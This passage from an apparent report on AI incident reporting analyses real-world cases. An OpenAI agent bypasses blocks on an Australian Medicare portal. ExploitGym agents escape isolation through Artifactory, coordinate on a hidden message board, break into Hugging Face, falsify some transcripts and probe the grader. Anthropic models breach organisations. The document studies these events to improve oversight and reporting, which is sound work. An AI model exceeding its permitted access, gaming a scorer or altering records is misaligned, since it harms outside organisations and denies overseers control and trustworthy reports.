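An incident in Australia in 2026 showed what can happen when a company decides for itself when to report. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) explains that the agent ran on an experimental model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. The agent's task was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. When the website blocked some of its requests, the agent got around the blocks and read non-public files.

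Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of messages that the government released on 23 November.

| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the intrusion during a review of past runs |
| 10 September, 02:42 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
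| 11 September, 14:12 | The agency's security staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability, inform the Australian Signals Directorate and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident |

OpenAI sent the email about four weeks after it had documented the intrusion, and the agency took the portal offline more than five days after receiving it. The form of the report probably caused part of the second delay. OpenAI wrote about a "security vulnerability" and used an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, as a researcher might when reporting a flaw she had found. But OpenAI was reporting that its own agent had already exploited a flaw. Because of how the report was presented, the agency's staff began by checking whether the vulnerability was real.

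The email did give the main facts. The agent had read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file, and OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent accessed personal information. By 18 September, a briefing for the responsible minister said there was no evidence that anyone had accessed "patient-level records, personal information, credentials or data". Unless "data" had a narrow meaning, the briefing was more reassuring than OpenAI's account.

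OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions from a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, and had since learned "that it is better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Kwon explained the choice of inbox by saying that staff had thought of the breach as a technical situation and had looked for technical contacts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He added that OpenAI now monitored training runs in real time, which had let it alert the state of New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours.

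The intrusion clearly exposed a gap in the law, though the harm it did is less clear. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that notifying was at their discretion, and that both would welcome a duty to report. Foreign laws would have been of little use. The Cyber Resilience Act's duty on manufacturers would not have applied to OpenAI, which did not make the portal, and an agent pursuing a research question does not fit the term "malicious actor" well. California's law would have applied only if there had been injury, or deception of the developer that increased catastrophic risk. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest, because it covers cyberattacks involving a model, but the model was experimental and the target was outside the EU.

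On 10 November, Australia accepted all 18 recommendations from a government review. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said they included mandatory reporting, but under the recommendations the government need only "consider" it, and there is no start date. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly". The legislation is due in 2027, so Australia had no such duty in December 2026. The review's full report remains unpublished, so outsiders cannot check how it reached its recommendations.

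Whether the intrusion broke existing law is also unsettled. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a republished news report, says the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### Short deadlines and duplicate reports

The Medicare case supports a short deadline for the first notice. OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. But Services Australia still had to confirm the vulnerability itself, so the extra weeks saved it little work. The delay also left the portal open to anyone else who found the same route. Early notice lets a victim preserve logs it might otherwise delete, and only the victim can see some of the evidence.

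The usual objection to requiring early reports is that they are often wrong. After LiteLLM's second compromise, in October 2026, the company first suspected the wrong cause, and an authority that warned others on that basis would have sent them looking in the wrong place. The EU's staged reports largely address this because a company can state in an early warning that an attack happened and explain the cause later, provided the authority does not treat the first version as final. A single 72-hour report with no planned update would create more pressure to guess.

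A stronger objection is that the law can require duplicate reports, often written by the same people who are containing the attack. In the worked example, Tern has to prepare separate reports for the AI Office and the data protection authority within a few days. The EU's "report once" platform would not help, because it serves only the Cyber Resilience Act. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a common entry point for reports under several EU laws and a longer, 96-hour deadline for reporting data breaches.

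American companies have made the same complaint about CIRCIA. MeriTalk reports that many comments on the proposal asked for lighter duties, clearer definitions and a better fit with other federal rules. The proposal exempts a company that has already reported to another federal agency, but only if that agency has agreed to share information with CISA. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying that "a lot of attention" has gone into fitting the final rule, which has not yet been published, to existing requirements.

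A data protection authority needs to know whose chats the intruder read, while a response team needs to know how the intruder got into Hatch. Neither needs a full answer on the first day, so both could start from the same short notice that gives the time, the affected systems and a person to call. The impact statement described earlier already contains most of this information.

Collecting reports also creates a risk. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* argues that a register of exploited flaws, many of them unfixed, would be an extraordinary target for attackers. EU rules let the first response team delay sharing a report in exceptional cases. One ground for delay involves a mitigation within 72 hours, and if none arrives by then, the team must pass the report on, according to the legal text reproduced by Springlex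 (2026). A delay limits how many people know about the flaw for a few days, but it does not protect the platform that holds the reports.

Companies may also hesitate to report if the report could be used against them. The Cyber Resilience Act states that the mere act of notifying does not increase a company's liability. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) describes two Australian recommendations that could conflict. One would protect developers who promptly disclose incidents and near misses, and the other would make it a criminal offence for companies to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. A company that fears prosecution has a reason to consult its lawyers before it warns the victim, so the offence could slow reporting unless the protection is clear from the start.

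## What post-incident reports contain, and whether their lessons hold

Unlike the legal notices described above, a post-incident report is usually voluntary. An organisation publishes one if it wants others to learn from the incident.

### What readers need in order to learn

NIST's guide to incident response, Special Publication 800-61, is the usual starting point in the United States. The 2012 edition described a four-phase cycle that ended with a meeting, held within days of the incident's end, to discuss lessons learned. Revision 3, from April 2025, fits incident response into the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Because recovery can now take weeks or months, NIST advises teams to share lessons as soon as they find them. Under the framework, investigators should also establish the root cause, preserve the integrity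 of their evidence, and estimate and validate the size of the incident.

Revision 3 lists outcomes and lets organisations choose the format of a public report. The example of the fictional medical laboratory, where a technician opened a malicious model file, shows what such a report needs.

The report's timeline should record when each event happened and when the staff learned of it. Here the staff noticed an odd login six days after the file ran, and the report should explain how they noticed it. If someone saw it by chance, other laboratories cannot count on doing the same.

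The root cause was a loader that ran code from model files. There were also contributing causes, which made the incident possible or worse. The technician could open strangers' files on a computer that held the database password and a cloud key, and the cloud account did not record file reads. If the laboratory named only the root cause, it would install the new version of Larder and leave the password where it was.

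The impact section can reuse the impact statement, including its confidence levels and its notes on missing evidence. The report should also cover what worked, which authors often leave out. For example, the database's complete query log let the laboratory notify 412 patients instead of 60,000, which is useful to know when deciding whether to pay for such logs.

Every promised change needs an owner and a date, so that people can tell whether it is late, and a test, so that they can tell whether it worked.

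### Blameless review and its limits

Many software companies write these reports after a blameless review, in which reviewers assume that people acted reasonably on the information they had and ask why their decisions made sense at the time. Engineers who expect punishment may hide details needed to explain the incident. John Allspaw described blameless reviews at the online marketplace Etsy in 2012, and Google's 2016 handbook on site reliability engineering made the practice widely known.

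If the laboratory concludes only that the technician was careless, it will just remind staff to be careful. Asking why the technician downloaded a stranger's model might reveal that the approved models were a year out of date.

A blameless review can become so general that it explains nothing. A phrase like "the process failed" may hide a manager's decision to accept a known risk. Reports should leave out junior employees' names but state which role made each important decision, what that person knew and what rule applied. Blameless review also suits honest mistakes better than deliberate wrongdoing, and it does not settle legal responsibility, so lawyers may want a vaguer public account than engineers do.

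### Three accounts of the intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. But they reached the internet through Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages, and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

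Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an outside review for METR, which evaluates AI models. Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. According to Fortune (2026), the August reports are 37 and 91 pages long.

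| | Hugging Face, 16 July | OpenAI, 26 August | Wijk and colleagues, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Its own security data and over 17,000 recorded attacker actions | Its own logs, the agents' transcripts and information from affected companies | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files, supplied by OpenAI |
| Main period | The weekend of the intrusion | April to July | 7 to 13 July |
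| Important gap | Whose models were responsible | Why staff did not act on earlier warnings | Whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate |

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it said that it did not yet know who was responsible and was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customer data. Its users could replace their access tokens that day, without waiting six weeks for the full explanation.

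#### What the intruder took

The first disclosure described access to a limited set of internal datasets and "several credentials". Hugging Face later narrowed the customer content accessed to five datasets that seemed connected with ExploitGym or a related test, according to its timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

OpenAI gave a longer list. Its agents ran code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for databases, cloud services, a messaging platform and dozens of outside services. The two accounts do not necessarily conflict, because Hugging Face was counting customer content, while much of OpenAI's list concerns Hugging Face's own systems. But a customer who read only "five datasets" could easily underestimate how far the agents got.

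Hugging Face also reported that its published packages and container images were clean. OpenAI adds that an agent altered a private source repository and started an automated build, although the change never reached a release. Both statements can be true, but the second is more useful to other companies because it shows that they need to check their build systems after a similar intrusion.

The accounts also differ on one of the two faults that let the attacker in. On 16 July Hugging Face wrote that both allowed the attacker to run code. According to the later timeline, only one did, and the other returned the contents of files on the server. A company that searched its own systems only for places where a dataset can run code might therefore miss a fault that lets a dataset read files.

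The time window is harder to reconcile. Hugging Face reconstructed actions from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI found that an agent had used a Hugging Face user's exposed token on 13 May, and that other agents had used six such tokens on 26 May. OpenAI has no evidence that the activity on 26 May was part of the July attack. Either way, token owners who checked their accounts only for the July dates would have missed the earlier use.

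#### Who attacked, and why

Hugging Face's later timeline refers to "the agent", but Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. Hugging Face probably could not have worked this out alone, because many of the actions reached it through the same outside computer.

It also had to infer the agents' intentions mainly from what they did. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues had transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway.

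Hugging Face believed the agent was trying to steal the benchmark's solutions, and OpenAI (2026) gave the same explanation on 21 July. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, also describes this mistaken belief but still calls looking up solutions online a primary driver.

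The explanations lead to different lessons. If the agents wanted answers, OpenAI could hide the answers better. If they already had the answers and were trying to satisfy a check that did not exist, hiding them would not have been enough. Removing impossible tasks and rewarding agents for stopping when they are stuck would help more. OpenAI's figures support this. Its models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

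The August reports also appear to disagree about whether agents altered the evidence. Wijk and colleagues estimate that agents falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, always on a small scale, by making it look as if they had run a different command. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different records. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not address the difference.

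### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's most useful contribution is its account of the weeks before the attack, which only OpenAI could have written.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
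| 5 July | An unauthorised account and other signs that agents controlled Artifactory | Took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of accounts linked to Artifactory | Began stopping ExploitGym, and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

On 27 June, the responders worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the second incident eight days later did not know the board existed or what the agents' communication meant. The monitoring tool had raised an alert and the responders had interpreted it correctly, but the information did not reach the people who decided whether to restart the tests.

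OpenAI does not explain what rule the on-call staff applied on 27 June, or why the earlier finding did not reach the leaders. A blameless review ought to answer both questions without naming anyone. OpenAI writes that it is still reviewing its response process, so the explanation may be unfinished rather than withheld.

OpenAI's two publications of 26 August also differ in wording. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the shorter summary that they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stated more bluntly that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". The table supports that claim for 27 June. On 5 July staff did act, but their repair was incomplete.

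In its first announcement, on 21 July, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The technical report adds that the alert of 19 July came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, and concerned agents that were by then attacking OpenAI's own systems. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Staff linked the agents to the intrusion three days later, when they found that credentials the agents had collected matched ones Hugging Face already knew the attacker had taken.

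OpenAI openly corrected some of its early statements. On 21 July it blamed GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which suggested a product on its way to customers. In a dated update a week later, OpenAI explained that the second model was an internal prototype it had never intended to release. It also disclosed that agents had used four accounts on other services. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that such changes are not a failure of public reporting, provided that companies date them and make them openly. Anyone who acted on the first version can then see what has changed.

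### What OpenAI withheld, and what the outside review added

OpenAI refers to one of the services whose accounts the agents used as "Organization 1" instead of naming it. This is defensible, because OpenAI found no sign of harm to the service beyond a single user's account. But the service's other users do not know that they might want to check their own accounts.

The outside reviewers worked under tighter limits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, apart from a general description of the terms and scope. It let them quote no more than thirty passages of the agents' reasoning, and withheld some figures and some details of how the main model was trained. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge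 considering, while drafting, whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future.

Even so, the review gave readers new findings, including the number of agents and a different account of their motive. It also shows why reviewers should be able to question how a company selects the evidence. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the reviewers pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To check how complete the new set was, the reviewers picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

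The three reviewers had far too much material to read in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. The agents made mistakes that the reviewers sometimes took a while to notice. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the reviewers could not rule out that it had misled them. Hugging Face had also used AI for its own analysis. Commercial models refused to process the attack data, so Hugging Face ran an open-weight model on its own machines. It advises other organisations to have such a model ready before an incident.

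The review's scope excluded the subjects that matter most for judging OpenAI's lessons: the safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans. According to The Decoder, METR thinks an independent investigation should also establish whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate key findings, but OpenAI's report does not separate what CrowdStrike confirmed from what OpenAI concluded alone. Readers therefore have little independent evidence about the missed warnings or the planned fixes.

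Legal risk may have influenced some of these choices, since a company facing it has good reason to choose carefully between "could" and "should". OpenAI's outside lawyers had retained CrowdStrike, which is a common arrangement and can help keep an investigator's work confidential in US lawsuits. Schneier, a security expert, publicly asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under US computer-crime law.

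The attack also led to ordinary vulnerability records. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, points to Artifactory release notes that list eight CVEs credited to OpenAI. Administrators can use these records to decide which version to install. They can also learn from the incident reports that a server meant only to fetch packages can become a way out of a closed network, which would be worth checking in any similar product.

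### Anthropic's disclosures

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. One model had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, and the package ran on 15 systems. That figure excludes copies that were downloaded but never ran.

In a follow-up of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic wrote that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Pausing work prevents the same failure only until the work restarts, so to judge whether the lesson will hold, readers need to know what had to change before then and who checked that it had.

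In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, so the three it disclosed in July were only those it had found or chosen to disclose by then. A company that reports a total while still searching should describe it as the total so far.

### Looking for the same flaw elsewhere

A correct lesson may still not reach the people who need it. Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications on language models, used a messaging library called ZeroMQ to pass data between programs. The toolkit unpacked the messages in a way that could run code hidden in them. This weakness, CVE-2024-50050, was the same type as Larder's, but in a network message instead of a model file. Meta fixed it in October 2024 by switching to a format that holds only data.

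In November 2025 the security company Oligo reported finding the same unsafe pattern in several inference servers, the programs that run models and return their answers. They included vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Oligo called the problem ShadowMQ. Developers had copied code from one project to another, and one of them noted in a comment that an SGLang file was adapted from vLLM.

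NVIDIA and Modular fixed their copies. vLLM's maintainers left the flaw in an older part of their software, no longer used by default, because fixing it would have required extensive changes. When Oligo published, it considered SGLang's fixes incomplete, and Microsoft's research server Sarathi-Serve was still unpatched.

A company that tracked only the first CVE ID would have updated Llama Stack and missed the others. A software bill of materials might not have helped, because it normally lists whole components, not a few lines that a programmer copied from another project. The company would have had to search its code for the pattern.

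After a fix, the team should therefore write down what made the code unsafe and look for it in the rest of the product, in related products and in any project the code came from. If the search finds a copy in somebody else's software, the team has a new vulnerability to report. The team can also add an automatic check that rejects new code with the same pattern, since a programmer might otherwise copy the old version back in a year later.

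### Testing the fix

NVIDIA's Container Toolkit lets containers, which are isolated packages of software, use a machine's graphics processors. Wiz found that a specially made container could escape its isolation and reach the host machine's files. NVIDIA fixed this flaw, CVE-2024-0132, in version 1.16.2 in September 2024. In February 2025 it disclosed a way around that fix, CVE-2025-23359, and fixed the bypass in version 1.17.4.

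Both flaws let an attacker change where a file's location led after the software had checked it but before the software used it. An administrator who installed the first fix promptly would have recorded the job as finished, but the machines stayed exposed for more than four months.

As with Larder, the team should repeat the original attack and then vary it. For the Container Toolkit, varying it would have meant looking for other moments when a container could change a location after the check. The finder is a good person to ask because she knows how the attack works and has no stake in the repair.

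OpenAI's repair of 5 and 6 July had a similar weakness. Staff blocked the flaw that had let agents become administrators of Artifactory and removed a shared password. On 6 July three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, which might have suggested that the repair had worked. Thirty-five hours later, agents were on the internet again by a different route. A better test would have checked whether any test environment could reach an outside server by any route, and given a skilled tester several days to find one.

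A fix also has to reach the machines that need it. The supplier of a hosted service can usually confirm this, but the supplier of downloadable software may know only how often people download the new version, so each user organisation has to count its own machines. A count such as "41 of 44 servers run the fixed version, and the other three are offline" is more useful than "We have updated". Administrators should also check the settings, because version 1.17.4 of the Container Toolkit has an option that restores some of the older, riskier behaviour.

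Attackers can keep exploiting a flaw long after it becomes known. They were still exploiting exposed Ray servers two years after the first known attacks. OpenAI's agents found several previously unknown flaws but did not always rely on them. On 19 July they took over a machine at OpenAI by adapting an existing exploit for a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel.

### From a vague lesson to a testable one

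"Improve monitoring" is probably the most common lesson in post-incident reports, and almost any later action can count as fulfilling it. A testable lesson describes a result that somebody could fail to achieve.

| Vague lesson | Testable version |
|---|---|
| Improve monitoring | When a tester tries to reach the internet from a closed environment, an alert reaches a person within five minutes, including at weekends |
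| Strengthen isolation | In a five-day exercise, testers cannot contact an outside server from the closed environment by any route |
| Clarify escalation | In an unannounced drill, the engineer on duty stops the run within 30 minutes unless there is evidence of a false alarm |
| Rotate credentials | Every old password and key fails when somebody tries to use it |
| Notify affected parties sooner | The victim receives a first notice within 24 hours of confirmation, at an address that somebody monitors |

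Some of the published lessons are specific enough to test, or nearly so. Hugging Face promised that a serious alert would reach a responder "in minutes, any day of the week", and only needs to specify how many minutes. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity that triggered the alert if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule addresses what went wrong on 27 June, and a drill could test it. Most of OpenAI's other promised changes have no named owner or completion date, and it describes several as still in development.

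OpenAI also writes that if its current monitoring system had been running in July, it would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the new monitoring works, because OpenAI improved it with hindsight, and a system can easily recognise an attack that its designers have studied. A test on attacks its designers had never seen would be more convincing. An earlier alert is also useful only if staff act on it, which they did not do on 27 June.

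OpenAI also found in an experiment that the instructions and controls of its public product reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. How many agents would still attack depends on the starting rate. If one agent in ten would otherwise have attacked, a hundredfold reduction would leave one in a thousand, or about ten in a run of 10,000. The July tests involved tens of thousands of agents, so the improvement alone might not prevent another attack.

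Early evidence on whether the lesson about notification held is mixed. The August report included a promise of clearer responsibility for notifying affected parties, but OpenAI took another two weeks to report the Medicare intrusion, which it had already documented. It notified New South Wales of a later intrusion much more quickly.

### A short report template

An organisation can publish a first version with gaps and fill them later. It should date every change and keep the earlier versions available.

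| Section | What to write |
|---|---|
| Version | Date, authors, what has changed since the last version, and when to expect the next |
| Summary | What happened, who may be affected and what they should do now |
| Timeline | For each event, when it happened and when staff learned of it, in UTC, including warnings that nobody acted on |
| Detection | What revealed the incident, and what should have revealed it earlier |
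| Causes | The root cause and the contributing causes, with the evidence for each; roles instead of names |
| Impact | The current impact statement, with confidence levels and missing evidence |
| What worked | Precautions and decisions that limited the harm |
| Limits | What the authors withheld and why; what outside reviewers could examine, and who set their scope |
| Related flaws | CVE IDs or other identifiers, and the result of the search for similar flaws |
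| Changes | The table below, updated until every test has passed |

These rows show how the laboratory might fill in its table of changes on 20 March.

| Change | Owner | Due | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install Larder 2.2 | Head of IT | 17 March | A harmless test file cannot run its code on any machine that opens models | Passed on 31 of 33 machines; two are offline and remain blocked |
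| Find other unsafe loaders | Lead developer | 24 March | A search of all programs finds no loader that runs code from files | One found in an old image viewer; supplier notified |
| Record file reads in the cloud account | Cloud administrator | 20 March | Opening a test file creates a log entry within an hour | Passed |
| Remove stored passwords from technicians' computers | Database administrator | 27 March | A search finds none, and the old passwords no longer work | Not yet tested |
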